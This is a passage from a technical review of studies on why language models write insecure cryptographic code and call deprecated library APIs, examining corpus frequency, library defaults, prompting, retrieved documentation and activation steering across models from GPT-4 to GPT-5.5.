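For OAuth, GPT-4 used the authorization code grant, in which the program receives a code once the user agrees and exchanges it for an access token. The researchers cite this secure choice as an example of copying. It is also the generally recommended method, so following good advice would lead to the same choice as following the majority. Good advice does not explain why all 47 OAuth programs left out the `state` parameter, a random value that protects against forged requests. Programmers often leave it out too, which fits the frequency hypothesis, but a general tendency to write short code would have the same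 effect.

The researchers also give the example of hard-coded keys (keys written into the source code). They call these one of the most common misuses on GitHub, although the study they cite for this was about Python. Constant or predictable keys appeared in 42% of GPT-4's programs for ordinary encryption, 90% for CBC and 95% for message authentication codes. One would expect similar rates across tasks if GPT-4 were simply reproducing an overall frequency.

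The wording of the task mattered even for the same function. When the prompt asked for a program that *encrypts* data, 6 of 30 programs had such a key, compared with 19 of 30 when it asked for one that *decrypts* data. This is because a program that encrypts can generate a new random key, but a program that decrypts needs the key used earlier, and the prompt does not specify where to find it. Writing a key into the code is the easiest way to complete the example. Tutorials probably do the same, so the frequency hypothesis could still be right, but testing it would require separate counts for encryption and decryption examples.

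### When Java chooses ECB

GPT-4 did worst on encryption when the prompt did not name a mode. All 89 programs contained a misuse, and 86 used ECB. Mousavi and colleagues note that ECB is widespread in code repositories, but they also point out that Java uses it by default.

A model can produce this misuse by leaving out the mode, without having learned anything about ECB. If the default were GCM, the same line of code would use a recommended mode and GPT-4's misuse rate would be lower, so the rate depends on the library's design as well as on the model.

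Static analysers do not distinguish between a missing mode and an explicit request for ECB. *Industrial Experience of Finding Cryptographic Vulnerabilities in Large-scale Codebases* (2020) lists both as the same kind of vulnerability. This makes sense for finding insecure programs, but for the frequency hypothesis they are different patterns. The default cannot explain an explicit "AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding", which must come from something the model has learned about modes. Mousavi and colleagues show one program that requests ECB explicitly but do not say how many of the 86 did. They published all the answers, so these programs could be counted.

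Programmers often leave out the mode. Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, counted the encryption settings in thousands of Android apps. Among the AES settings in their list of frequently used ones, CBC appeared 6,581 times, "AES" alone 4,803 times and explicit ECB 818 times, so most of the ECB uses among them came from leaving out the mode. The default and the frequency hypothesis can both be part of the explanation if the model learned from its corpus to leave out the mode and Java then defaulted to ECB.

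But ECB's share, counting omissions, was about 46% in that list and 97% in GPT-4's answers. A low temperature would not explain the gap, because CBC was the majority choice and sharpening the distribution should have pushed the output away from ECB. The same is true if the model chooses token by token, because 61% of the AES settings continued with a slash after "AES", and most of those went on to name CBC. ECB's share of relevant calls in Android apps, for all ciphers together, also fell from 53% in 2012 to 29% in 2016, according to Muslukhov and colleagues.

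Android apps are not GPT-4's training corpus, and ECB may be much more common in tutorials and forum posts, which probably resemble chatbot requests more than apps do. Firouzi and Ghafari (2024), in *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, searched 3,426 Stack Overflow posts about Java encryption. They found security violations in 92% of the posts, and in a sample they read closely, ECB and CBC were the most common violations. But their rules count any use of CBC as a violation, so the 92% cannot be compared with GPT-4's 62%.

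The models had learned the safe patterns as well as the unsafe ones, so ignorance doesn't explain the misuse well either. The request influenced which pattern they used. Firouzi and Ghafari gave 100 of the insecure questions to GPT-3.5, an older model, and its answers repeated almost every violation in the questions. When they asked it for a secure solution, it identified ECB as vulnerable in almost every case. Mousavi and colleagues found similar behavior with hashing. GPT-4 sometimes used MD5 in the code while recommending SHA-256 in the accompanying text.

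Java's default also doesn't explain the results for CBC. When the prompt asked for CBC, 71 of 86 programs used a predictable IV, even though the cipher can generate a random one if the program doesn't supply an IV. Egele and colleagues found that Google's AdMob advertising library relied on this. GPT-4 wrote extra code to replace a safe default with an unsafe value. It may have copied a common habit, or it may have used a constant for convenience, because decryption needs the same IV and the program doesn't have to store or send a constant.

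Defaults further complicate the comparison with GitHub because they affect programmers as well as models. Egele and colleagues complained that the documentation of Java's `Cipher` class did not mention that ECB was the default. Oracle's *JDK Providers Documentation* now recommends always naming the mode and padding, and OpenJDK's *Add note to Cipher javadoc about using full transformation* proposed adding similar advice to the class's own documentation. An API that is easy to misuse will probably have a high misuse rate among both programmers and models, even if the models do not copy the programmers' mistakes. So even a strong correlation across many APIs would not prove that frequency in the corpus causes the models' misuse.

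Mousavi and colleagues are uncertain why misuse rates differ between APIs. They suggest both the API's complexity and the training data, which they could not inspect, as possible reasons. OAuth, for instance, involves several parties and many parameters, and every program that used it contained a misuse. They also warn that 30 answers per task may be too few for sound statistical conclusions.

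## The same Java tasks in 2026: newer models, instructions and reference material

The 62% figure for GPT-4 dates from 2023. In 2026, *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* tested two newer models on the JCA and JSSE tasks and varied what accompanied the task in the prompt. The models were not retrained between conditions, so whatever they had learned about how common each usage pattern is stayed the same. Any difference in a model's results between conditions must therefore come from the prompt or from chance.

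The tasks cover 12 functions, nine from JCA and three from JSSE, with three wordings each. The researchers ran all 36 wordings 30 times under each of 11 conditions on both models, which produced 23,760 programs. The models were the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, an older model whose weights Meta has published. A program counted as valid if it used the required API and compiled, after small repairs such as adding a missing import. The first author checked every valid program by hand before looking at CryptoGuard's findings, then reexamined the disagreements.

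With no security advice in the prompt, 569 of Llama's 973 valid programs (58.5%) contained a misuse, as did 373 of GPT-5.5's 1,019 (36.6%). GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-4.

GPT-5.5 may well do better in normal use than in these tests. It ran with its reasoning switched off. Reasoning text becomes part of the context for the code and could include security considerations missing from the prompt. The model also had a single attempt, whereas a coding agent can run a program and revise it. There seem to be no published tests of cryptographic API use on models released since mid-2026.

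### Where the misuse occurs

For six of the 12 functions, every valid program from Llama contained a misuse. These were symmetric encryption, message authentication codes, keys derived from passwords, and all three JSSE functions: opening an encrypted connection, checking the server's name and validating its certificate. The reviewer found no misuse in Llama's programs for public-key encryption and digital signatures. GPT-5.5 also had no misuses in those two functions or in random numbers, but it often misused the APIs for key derivation, key storage and encrypted connections.

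These rates don't track how often programmers misuse each class. In the 2019 sample of GitHub projects, nearly all uses of both `Cipher` and `Signature` were wrong. Java programs use `Cipher` for both symmetric and public-key encryption, yet Llama's misuse rate was 100% for one and zero for the other. The GitHub study's stricter rules may explain part of the gap, but a single misuse rate for `Cipher` cannot predict both of Llama's results.

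The researchers suggest that models fail where a task requires several security decisions that the prompt doesn't mention. To derive a key from a password, a program needs a random salt (a value mixed in with the password), enough iterations, and a safe way to obtain the password. Signature tasks in this benchmark mainly require one number, the key length, to be large enough.

Because a single mistake makes a program count as misuse, tasks with many decisions can have high misuse rates even if the model usually makes the secure choice. But a rate of 100% suggests that the model almost always gets at least one particular decision wrong. A common insecure pattern could explain that, but so could a prompt that asks for a complete program in a single class, where a constant is the easiest source for a password.

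### Asking for security, and supplying documents

In one condition, the researchers added an instruction to write secure, modern code and avoid "insecure or outdated algorithms and modes". The instruction named no algorithm, class or parameter.

In the other conditions, the researchers added reference material from a collection of 2,954 passages. Almost all of it was official documentation, either descriptions of individual APIs or guides for developers. The collection also contained 20 secure code examples and 13 warnings that each described a misuse, its consequences and how to avoid it. A search program compared the task with the passages and put the five best matches into the prompt. One program, BM25, matched keywords, and three others compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In another condition, the first author picked the passages by hand.

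The table shows the percentage of valid programs that contained a misuse.

| Added to the task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| Security instruction | 53.3% | 17.7% |
| Passages found by keyword | 50.6% | 13.2% |
| Passages found by embedding (three programs) | 25.8–29.5% | 5.6–14.2% |
| Passages picked by hand | 21.5% | 9.1% |
| API documentation only | 45.7% | 23.1% |
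| Developer guides only | 39.4% | 14.0% |
| Code examples only | 21.4% | 10.5% |
| Misuse warnings only | 29.5% | 0.0% |

The security instruction halved GPT-5.5's misuse rate but made little difference to Llama's. Llama did much better with code examples than with documentation. This may be why keyword search (BM25) helped it so little, since about three-quarters of the passages it retrieved came from developer guides. By contrast, 62% of the passages that one embedding model retrieved were code examples, though these made up less than 1% of the collection.

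Some of these differences could be due to the choice of tasks. Thirty answers to the same prompt are not independent, so the researchers estimated the uncertainty by resampling functions and wordings. When they compared each type of material on its own with an embedding search of the whole collection, only the effect of the warnings on GPT-5.5 was clearly larger than this uncertainty.

With the warnings, GPT-5.5 produced 1,016 valid programs, and the reviewer found no misuse in any of them. The share of valid programs was 94.1%, almost the same as with the task alone (94.4%), so the model did not avoid misuse by producing fewer working programs. Even if all 64 invalid programs had contained a misuse, the rate would have been only 6%. However, the warnings described the same types of misuse that the reviewer was looking for, so the result shows that GPT-5.5 can avoid a mistake when the prompt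 describes it, but not that it would avoid other mistakes.

### A default is not a limit

A model's default is how often it picks each option when the prompt doesn't specify one. Its limit is how far prompting alone can change those rates. Corpus frequency could largely determine the default but be of little use for predicting the limit.

This follows from the way a model conditions on context. Let c stand for the kind of code that the model takes itself to be continuing, such as a quick example or a carefully reviewed product. The default share of ECB is then an average over these kinds:

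p(ECB | task) = Σ_c p(c | task) × p(ECB | task, c)

Suppose 90% of the relevant corpus is quick examples, 95% of which use ECB, and the other 10% is reviewed code, 5% of which uses it. ECB's share of the corpus is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%. A model that has learned this corpus perfectly will use ECB in 86% of its answers to the bare task, so proportional reproduction holds exactly. If a sentence in the prompt makes it certain that reviewed code should follow, this misuse drops to 5%. The added sentence doesn't change the rate for the bare task, but retraining on cleaned data can, because it changes the weights.

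In the Java study, the drop from 36.6% to 17.7% with a general instruction must come from something GPT-5.5 had already learned, because the instruction gave it nothing to copy. Results with a code example reveal less about what a model already knew, since it can copy the example without having learned the secure pattern in training.

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of this kind, although its tasks go well beyond cryptography. A language model first reads the task and predicts which weaknesses from a public catalogue might arise. The prompt for the model that writes the code then includes the catalogue's descriptions and countermeasures for those weaknesses. On a benchmark of tasks that tend to produce vulnerable code, on average 33.9% of programs were safe with a general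 request for security, compared with 91.2% with this method.

When the researchers supplied only the numbers and names of the predicted weaknesses, the share was still 88.0%, compared with 44.2% for randomly chosen weaknesses. A name such as "use of a broken cryptographic algorithm" doesn't contain the code for a fix, so the models must already have been able to write the fix and needed only a prompt naming what could go wrong. Xu and colleagues call this "knowledge dormancy".

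Instructions don't always work. In the C experiments of *Broken by Default*, an explicit security prompt improved results by only 4 percentage points on average. For memory allocation, even telling the models to guard against overflow had no measurable effect. *Broken by Default* concludes that the insecure patterns are "baked into the model's generation prior". Yet when five models reviewed vulnerable programs they had written, they detected the problem in 70 of 89 cases, so the failure of the instruction does not show that they lacked the knowledge.

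A model can also explain a security rule correctly and still get the API wrong. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, asked three older models, including GPT-4o, to encrypt data with specified Rust libraries. One prompt told the models to first explain how to generate keys and nonces (values that a program must never reuse with the same key, like the IV in GCM). Only 4 of the 60 programs compiled, compared with 21 of 60 for a plain request. Most of the failed programs called functions that don't exist, even where the models had explained the rules correctly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, describes a similar "knowledge–actuation gap" between understanding security concepts and writing working code that applies them.

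Low frequency could be a limit here if the models had seen too few examples of these libraries to learn their function names, but Elsayed and colleagues did not count the examples. They also sampled at temperature 0, so the ten attempts for each setup may be nearly identical, and the 240 programs provide less evidence than 240 independent ones would. The limit is clearer for an API such as Play Integrity, which came out too late for GPT-4's training data. Asking for good practice could not have led GPT-4 to use it, but including documentation in the prompt might have.

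### Steering a model toward secure calls

Activation steering, like prompting, can change a model's output without changing its weights. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates layer by layer. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the activations at one layer while the model writes its answer. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues used this technique in *Many Repairs, One Direction* (October 2026) to make models choose secure cryptographic calls more often.

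They started with 12,000 programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python, covering ten types of misuse from the Java benchmark, with some adaptations. GPT-5.6 then rewrote each program in a secure and an insecure version in each of four code layouts, producing 48,000 pairs. The two programs in a pair perform the same task but differ in one decision, such as whether to use CBC or ECB, a random or constant IV, or SHA-256 or SHA-1.

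The researchers ran both programs of a pair through the model they wanted to steer. They averaged the activations over each program and subtracted one average from the other:

d = h(secure) − h(insecure)

These differences mostly grouped by type of misuse rather than by language. Replacing SHA-1 with SHA-256 in Python changed the activations in much the same direction as the same repair in C#. Different repairs had less in common, but they still overlapped. The researchers scaled all the differences to the same length, because otherwise a few types of misuse would have dominated, and then extracted one direction v that fitted as many types as possible. During generation, they replaced each activation h at the chosen layer with

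h′ = h + ασv

Here σ measures how much activations vary between programs, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model toward misuse instead.

The researchers tested five open-weight models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They did not test GPT-5.6. For each setting, they collected 6,000 answers to 200 prompts at a temperature of 0.8. The table shows the percentage of answers that made the secure choice and the percentage that were both secure and valid. Valid answers passed checks such as compiling and calling the necessary functions.

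| Model | Secure, pushed toward misuse | Secure, no steering | Secure, steered | Secure and valid, no steering | Secure and valid, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2% | 62.1% | 77.1% | 47.5% | 57.2% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 28.6% | 46.3% | 56.7% | 21.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.2% | 56.2% | 67.0% | 44.8% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 50.4% | 64.2% | 69.5% | 50.6% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 50.8% | 61.9% | 68.7% | 55.8% | 60.9% |

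Steering raised the rate of secure choices by 5 to 15 points. The rate rose for every model in all four languages, and the gain was always largest in Java. Llama's rate in Java, for example, rose from 53.5% to 81.3%.

The vector is the same for every task and contains only a few thousand numbers, so it seems unlikely to store the names and parameters of secure calls in four languages. These probably come from the model's weights. Without steering, the models already made the secure choice about half the time or more, which is direct evidence that they had learned it. Steering appears to change how often the model chooses each of the alternatives it already represents.

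The vector also raised secure choices by 3.9 to 13.2 points for types of misuse that the researchers had left out when they built it. The models therefore seem to represent something that different secure choices have in common, which could be security itself or a broader property such as careful or modern code. Either would fit the idea that the model has learned several kinds of code and that the prompt usually doesn't specify which kind to write.

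Even with steering, no model made the secure choice in more than half of the tasks involving hard-coded passwords. Steering lowered DeepSeek's rate for random salts from 68.8% to 62.8%. It also reduced validity in four of the five models, and doubling its strength lowered the share of programs that were both secure and valid in four models. The researchers compared their vector with other steering methods but not with a plain security instruction, which would have been a useful baseline.

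### Vulnerable examples in the prompt

If a secure example can improve a model's code, an insecure one might make it worse. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey with the same short title, tested this on six models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. For each of 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions from real projects, each model was given either the vulnerable or the patched version and had to write a new function in the same style that solved a different problem. A language model then judged whether the new function had the weakness found in the vulnerable version.

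On average, it found the weakness in 48.7% of functions written after a vulnerable example and 45.4% of those written after a patched one. The differences for individual models ranged from 1.0 to 5.5 points, and none was statistically significant. Prompts that asked the model to imitate the example more closely gave similar results. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had not picked up vulnerabilities from the prompt and that the weaknesses they wrote reflect entrenched behavior.

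This seems to conflict with the Java results, where code examples reduced Llama's misuse rate by 37 points. It also differs from the 2021 experiment in which Copilot wrote vulnerable database code far more often after a vulnerable function than after a safe one. In both cases, the example dealt with the same kind of operation as the new code. Wu and colleagues asked for a solution to a different problem in a different domain, which might not need anything like the flawed line. An example may affect a model's choice only when the new program requires a similar choice.

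The experiment could also have missed a real effect. With 200 functions in each group, a true difference of ten points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. All six comparisons showed more vulnerabilities after a vulnerable example, but they are not six independent results because the models were given the same functions.

Errors by the judge would make a real difference look smaller. If it detects 80% of real weaknesses but also reports one in 40% of safe functions, a true difference of ten points shows up as only four:

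(0.80 − 0.40) × 10 = 4

These error rates are invented, but in a separate test in the same paper, language models were far from reliable at telling vulnerable C and C++ functions from safe ones. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were between 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

Wu and colleagues also found no sign that patched code made the models safer, but they compared it only with vulnerable code. They did not test prompts without examples, so they could not tell whether both kinds had moved the models away from their default behavior.

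## Deprecated and current Python functions

The example of GPT-4 choosing between Android's old Fingerprint API and its replacement did not show which was more common in public code. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) counted uses of both APIs in 145 such pairs in Python. Each pair has a deprecated API, which its maintainers advise people to stop using, and the replacement they recommend.

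Deprecated functions and their replacements are a good place to look for an effect of frequency, because public code contains both. They often do the same job, so one should be about as easy to write as the other. The official advice can also change while old code stays online. For example, the deep learning library PyTorch recommended `torch.lstsq` as the replacement for `torch.gels` in August 2019, then deprecated it in June 2021 in favor of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Wang and colleagues cite research in which programmers eventually updated only 22% of outdated uses.

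The researchers took the pairs from the documentation and change logs of eight libraries. They searched public repositories and found 9,022 functions that called a deprecated API and 19,103 that called a replacement. They made 28,125 prompts by cutting off each function just before the line with the call, and had seven models write the next line by greedy decoding. The models were CodeGen in three sizes, DeepSeek-Coder, StarCoder2, CodeLlama and GPT-3.5, all of which are now long out of date.

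### The deprecated usage rate

A program sorted the completions into those that called the deprecated API (D), those that called its replacement (R) and those that called neither. Wang and colleagues define the deprecated usage rate as

D / (D + R)

The deprecated usage rate leaves out completions that called neither API, which made up 77% to 91% of the total, depending on the model. The rate can therefore be very different from the output share. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) give an example in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, where the code had to check whether an object was close to its goal. One of five completions called the deprecated `torch.norm`, one called its replacement, `torch.linalg.norm`, and three measured closeness in other ways. The deprecated API therefore has an output share of 20% but a deprecated usage rate of 50%.

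Liu and colleagues report a deprecated usage rate of 37.4% for GPT-3.5, which they describe as the share of its API calls that were deprecated. But GPT-3.5 called either the deprecated API or its current replacement in only 13.2% of its completions, so only about 5% of all its completions called the deprecated one.

### Why the overall match is not independent evidence

The researchers found 28,125 uses in public code, 32% of which were deprecated. The models' overall deprecated usage rates ranged from 24.9% to 37.4%. This looks like good evidence that models reproduce usage patterns in proportion to their frequency in training data.

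However, the prompts came from the same functions that the researchers had counted, and the models usually made the same choice as the original programmer. The rate was 70% to 90% after code that had called a deprecated API, and 9% to 18% after code that had called a replacement. The overall rate is an average of these two, so it depends on how many prompts of each type there are. CodeLlama's results show how this works:

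| Original code called | Prompts | Completions that called either API | Of these, deprecated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated API | 9,022 | 21.6%, or about 1,949 | 86.9%, or about 1,693 |
| Replacement | 19,103 | 24.3%, or about 4,642 | 12.1%, or about 562 |

The overall rate is

(1,693 + 562) / (1,949 + 4,642) ≈ 34.2%

which is the figure that Wang and colleagues report. With equal numbers of the two types of prompt, it would have been

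(0.216 × 0.869 + 0.243 × 0.121) / (0.216 + 0.243) ≈ 47.3%

The model is the same in both calculations. By changing the mix of prompts, a researcher could get any rate between 12% and 87%.

A model that always repeated the original programmer's choice would have an overall rate of about 32%, even if it had learned nothing about which API is more common. A model that ignored the surrounding code and picked the deprecated API 32% of the time would have the same overall rate, but its rate would also be 32% for each type of prompt. The results rule out the second model. They are consistent with a model that has learned how common each API is in each context, as next-token training encourages, but also with memorization, since the prompts came from public code that the models may have seen in training.

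The same figures are weak evidence that greedy decoding did not amplify the overall majority. In the roughly 6,591 places where CodeLlama called either a deprecated API or its replacement, it used the deprecated one 34.2% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the programmers. For GPT-3.5, the equivalent rates were 37.4% for the model and 28.9% for the programmers. Replacements were about twice as common overall, so amplification should have made the models use deprecated APIs less often than the programmers had in the same places, but none of the seven models did.

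This does not rule out amplification for individual pairs, since the deprecated API is more common in some of them. The models may also have learned from older code than the researchers found. For example, the pairs cover about five years of library versions from January 2019, but DeepSeek-Coder's training data ended in February 2023, according to Liu and colleagues.

### Comparing the libraries

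Results for individual libraries are a harder test than an overall average. The table compares the share of deprecated uses the researchers found in public code with the approximate range of the models' deprecated usage rates.

| Library | Pairs | Deprecated uses found | Deprecated share | Deprecated usage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 3 | 567 of 3,555 | 16% | under 20% |
| TensorFlow | 57 | 1,491 of 6,321 | 24% | under 25% |
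| SciPy | 4 | 245 of 1,703 | 14% | 30–50% |
| scikit-learn | 18 | 985 of 2,182 | 45% | under 20% |
| PyTorch | 21 | 4,726 of 11,132 | 42% | 50–70% |
| seaborn | 3 | 904 of 2,233 | 40% | 20–60% |
| Pandas | 10 | 69 of 138 | 50% | 30–80% |
| Transformers | 29 | 100 of 163 | 61% | 40–100% |

For NumPy and TensorFlow, the models used deprecated APIs about as often as public code did. They used them much more often than public code for SciPy and much less often for scikit-learn. In PyTorch, which accounts for more than half of the deprecated uses, the replacement was more common in public code, but the models used the deprecated API more often. The ranges for the last three libraries are wide enough to fit almost any corpus share.

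The mix of prompts does not explain the two largest disagreements. If the models had followed the surrounding code in every library as closely as CodeLlama did overall, the rate would be about 46% for scikit-learn and 23% for SciPy. The scikit-learn rate may be low because the models mostly called neither API after outdated code, in which case those prompts would hardly count toward the rate.

This comparison is limited evidence, even where the figures agree. The prompts again come from the code that the researchers counted, so the agreement for NumPy and TensorFlow is no more independent than the overall match. A library's average combines different pairs, 57 for TensorFlow, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Some samples are very small. For Transformers, most models called either the deprecated or the current function in fewer than 30% of completions, which leaves fewer than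 50 completions for each of those models. The counts by library add up to 9,087 deprecated and 18,340 current uses, which differs slightly from the stated totals.

Most importantly, the search results are not the training data for any of these models. For StarCoder2, researchers could count both APIs in its training data, The Stack v2, and then test the model with prompts from newer or private code.

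### Clues in the surrounding code

Some prompts make it almost obvious which function comes next. In one that Wang and colleagues show, the code first checks that the installed version of PyTorch is 1.9.0 or later. That version deprecated `torch.lstsq`, and the programmer's next line called `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Other clues are less obvious, such as variable names or calls to other APIs from the same period.

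Greedy decoding reveals only which option a model prefers, so the researchers also measured how probable each option was. They fed the tokens of each API's name, one by one, to the six models other than GPT-3.5 and added up the logarithms of their probabilities:

log p(name | prompt) = Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens of the name)

They then used a paired t-test to compare the probabilities of the two names across all prompts of each type. In all six models, the deprecated name was more probable on average after outdated code, and the replacement was more probable after current code. The difference between the two prompt types is therefore present in the models' probabilities and is not just a product of greedy decoding.

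Adding up logarithms puts longer names at a disadvantage, and `torch.linalg.lstsq` is longer than `torch.lstsq`. But a name has the same length after either type of prompt, so length can't explain why the preference reverses. The researchers report p-values of approximately zero. With thousands of prompts, even a small average difference can produce p-values that low, so they don't measure how strongly the surrounding code affects the choice.

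To compare the two types of code, Wang and colleagues listed the names of all variables and called functions in the code that used each API. For each pair of APIs, they divided the number of names that appeared in both lists by the number of distinct names across the two, so identical lists would score 1. The average score was 0.266, and the researchers concluded that the contexts differ considerably and that this influences which API a model uses.

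The score is hard to interpret without a baseline, since two random samples of code that call the same API would also use many different names. It also depends on the relative lengths of the lists. If one list has 100 names and the other has the same 100 plus 300 more, the score is only 0.25. This matters because the researchers often found far more code for one API than for the other.

They also calculated a similarity score for each library and found that deprecated usage rates generally rose with similarity. They attribute this to similar contexts making it harder for models to predict which API belongs in the code, as when an API simply moves from one package to another. Transformers had by far the highest similarity (0.672) and rates of 40% to 100%, but seaborn's rates reached 60% despite the lowest similarity (0.054). Similarity can explain why a model doesn't follow the programmer's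 choice, but not why it would favor the deprecated API when the replacement is more common, as in PyTorch. Older training data or the shorter names of some deprecated APIs could explain that.

Liu and colleagues used the same 145 pairs to collect new prompts, this time only from code that called the replacement. They drew five completions for each of 65,596 prompts at a temperature of 0.8 and kept the prompts for which at least one completion called the deprecated API, which were only 6% to 9% of the total, depending on the model. Although the three models were small, with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, they rarely called the deprecated API when the surrounding code was up to date.

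### Newer models and specific library versions

More recent tests mostly measure whether a model can write code for a particular version of a library. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. In one task, the models had to fill in an API call missing from public code written for a known version. In two others, they had to name an API from a description or recall its parameters. The paper compared stable APIs, which stayed the same across all the versions studied, with evolving ones, which appeared, disappeared or changed.

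Even GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on evolving APIs than on stable ones. For most models, the gap was widest in the newest versions, and larger models in the Qwen3.5 family showed the same decline as smaller ones. This fits a frequency explanation, since people have had less time to write code for new versions. But API popularity could also explain part of the gap. Stable APIs outnumber evolving ones by almost six to one in the PyTorch task based on real code, compared with about one to one in the task based on documentation. Programmers seem to use stable APIs more, so models have probably seen more examples of them.

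Stating the required version in a comment in the prompt did not measurably improve the results, possibly because the surrounding code already contained similar clues. Describing what the missing call should do, without naming it, improved accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Much of the difficulty was therefore in guessing what the programmer wanted to do next, which probably also explains many of the completions in the earlier study that called neither API. When the models were wrong, they usually chose an API that existed in the required version but was not the intended one.

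*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) ran the generated code instead of checking API names. Each of its 328 problems specifies a library version, usually one old enough to be in the models' training data. The best models at the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved about half. In one failed answer, GPT-4o mini used an old setting for a seaborn plot, although the problem specified a version in which that setting had been replaced. Problems about new features were the hardest, with success rates of 25% to 50%, compared with 55% to 65% for changes in how an existing function behaves. New features have had less time to become common, but these problems may also have been more complex.

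Code models can also favor old library versions. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks based on Stack Overflow questions and asked them to state the version of each library they used. The models mostly chose the same few popular versions, released 9 to 31 months before the models' training cutoffs. In 37% to 56% of the tasks where a model stated a version, at least one chosen version had a known vulnerability, and most of these vulnerabilities were public before the model's cutoff. Asking the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference. A preference for versions that appear often in older code could explain these results, but testing this would require knowing each version's share of the training data.

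Deprecated code remains a problem in libraries that change quickly. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid et al., 2026) reports 49 uses of deprecated libraries by GPT-5 and 102 by Mistral on 300 tasks for frameworks such as LangChain. When the researchers added documentation and automatic checks, the counts fell to 31 and 40. They did not report how often the models could have made this mistake, so error rates can't be calculated from these counts.

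### When the prompt includes current documentation

In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) tested Gemini models on 117 requests for code that uses the Gemini API. An answer failed if it used one of Google's old libraries for the API. Without help, Gemini 3.0 Pro passed only 6.8% of the tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. With a "skill", a set of instructions that lists the current libraries and links to their documentation, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. The low scores without help probably reflect how little code for the new library was in the training data, but Google did not report any counts.

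Older models also mostly follow updated documentation, though they often make mistakes with the new API. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, descriptions of 270 library changes released after December 2023. On average, 75% of the programs adopted the change at least partly when the prompt contained a short description, and 93% did when it also contained the documentation. But only 66% of the programs that adopted the change with documentation ran successfully. Even when the researchers also asked the models to reason and check their work, 195 of the 2,970 programs ignored the change. About 32 of these (16.4%) used the old API. More often, the models left out what the update required.

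Coding agents can look up documentation, but only if they realize they need it. Cipollone and colleagues tested their models without tools or extended reasoning, but argue that the results still matter for agents. If an old API still runs, no error message prompts the agent to look for a newer one. In *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, by the software company Vercel, coding agents passed every test on new features of the web framework Next.js when their instructions always included an index of the documentation. When the documentation was in a skill that they had to choose to open, they did no better than without documentation. Explicit instructions to use the skill improved their results, but they still passed at most 79% of the tests.

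## Cloud APIs counted in an open corpus

Wang and colleagues counted deprecated functions in code they found by searching public repositories, which was not the training data of any model they tested. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) instead counted APIs in The Stack v2, the open collection of code used to train the StarCoder2 models. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 Python tasks that each require an API from Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure. These services rent out storage and computing power over the internet, and their libraries contain thousands of functions, from commonly used ones to ones so specialized or new that they barely appear in public code.

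### Counting APIs and checking calls

The researchers treated a file as AWS code if it imported one of Amazon's Python libraries, `boto3` and `botocore`, or if its path contained "aws", "boto" or "amazon". They used a similar rule for Azure. In these files, they counted each time a function with the API's name was called or defined. They classed APIs with 0 to 10 occurrences as low frequency, 11 to 100 as medium and more than 100 as high. These counts measure an API's popularity but not how each call uses it.

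Each task is a short unfinished program that imports the library, sets up a connection to the service and ends with a comment such as "Add a user to an IAM group" (IAM is Amazon's system for managing permissions). The model has to write the call. Because the programs are new, a model can't complete them by recalling one particular file. Such recall may explain many of the bugs that Copilot and Codex reproduced.

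To check a call, the researchers built a stub, an empty function that accepts the same arguments as the real one. A simplified stub for Azure's `delete_blobs`, which deletes stored files, would look like this:

```python
def delete_blobs(blobs, delete_snapshots=None, if_modified_since=None):
    pass
```

The call `delete_blobs("a.txt")` is valid because it fits the stub. A call without any file fails. `delete_blobs("a.txt", force=True)` also fails, because the stub has no `force` argument. The check doesn't contact Azure or look at the values, so a call that would delete the wrong file is also valid.

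### Valid calls by popularity and model size

Jain and colleagues tested 12 models, taking one answer per task with greedy decoding. The table shows the percentage of valid calls for seven of them. All are now old, including GPT-4o.

| Model | High frequency | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, 3 billion parameters | 84.39% | 37.33% | 11.61% |
| StarCoder2, 7 billion | 86.34% | 47.33% | 9.36% |
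| StarCoder2, 15 billion | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| DeepSeekCoder, 1.3 billion | 79.02% | 22.67% | 5.24% |
| DeepSeekCoder, 6.7 billion | 88.78% | 52.00% | 13.48% |
| DeepSeekCoder, 33 billion | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
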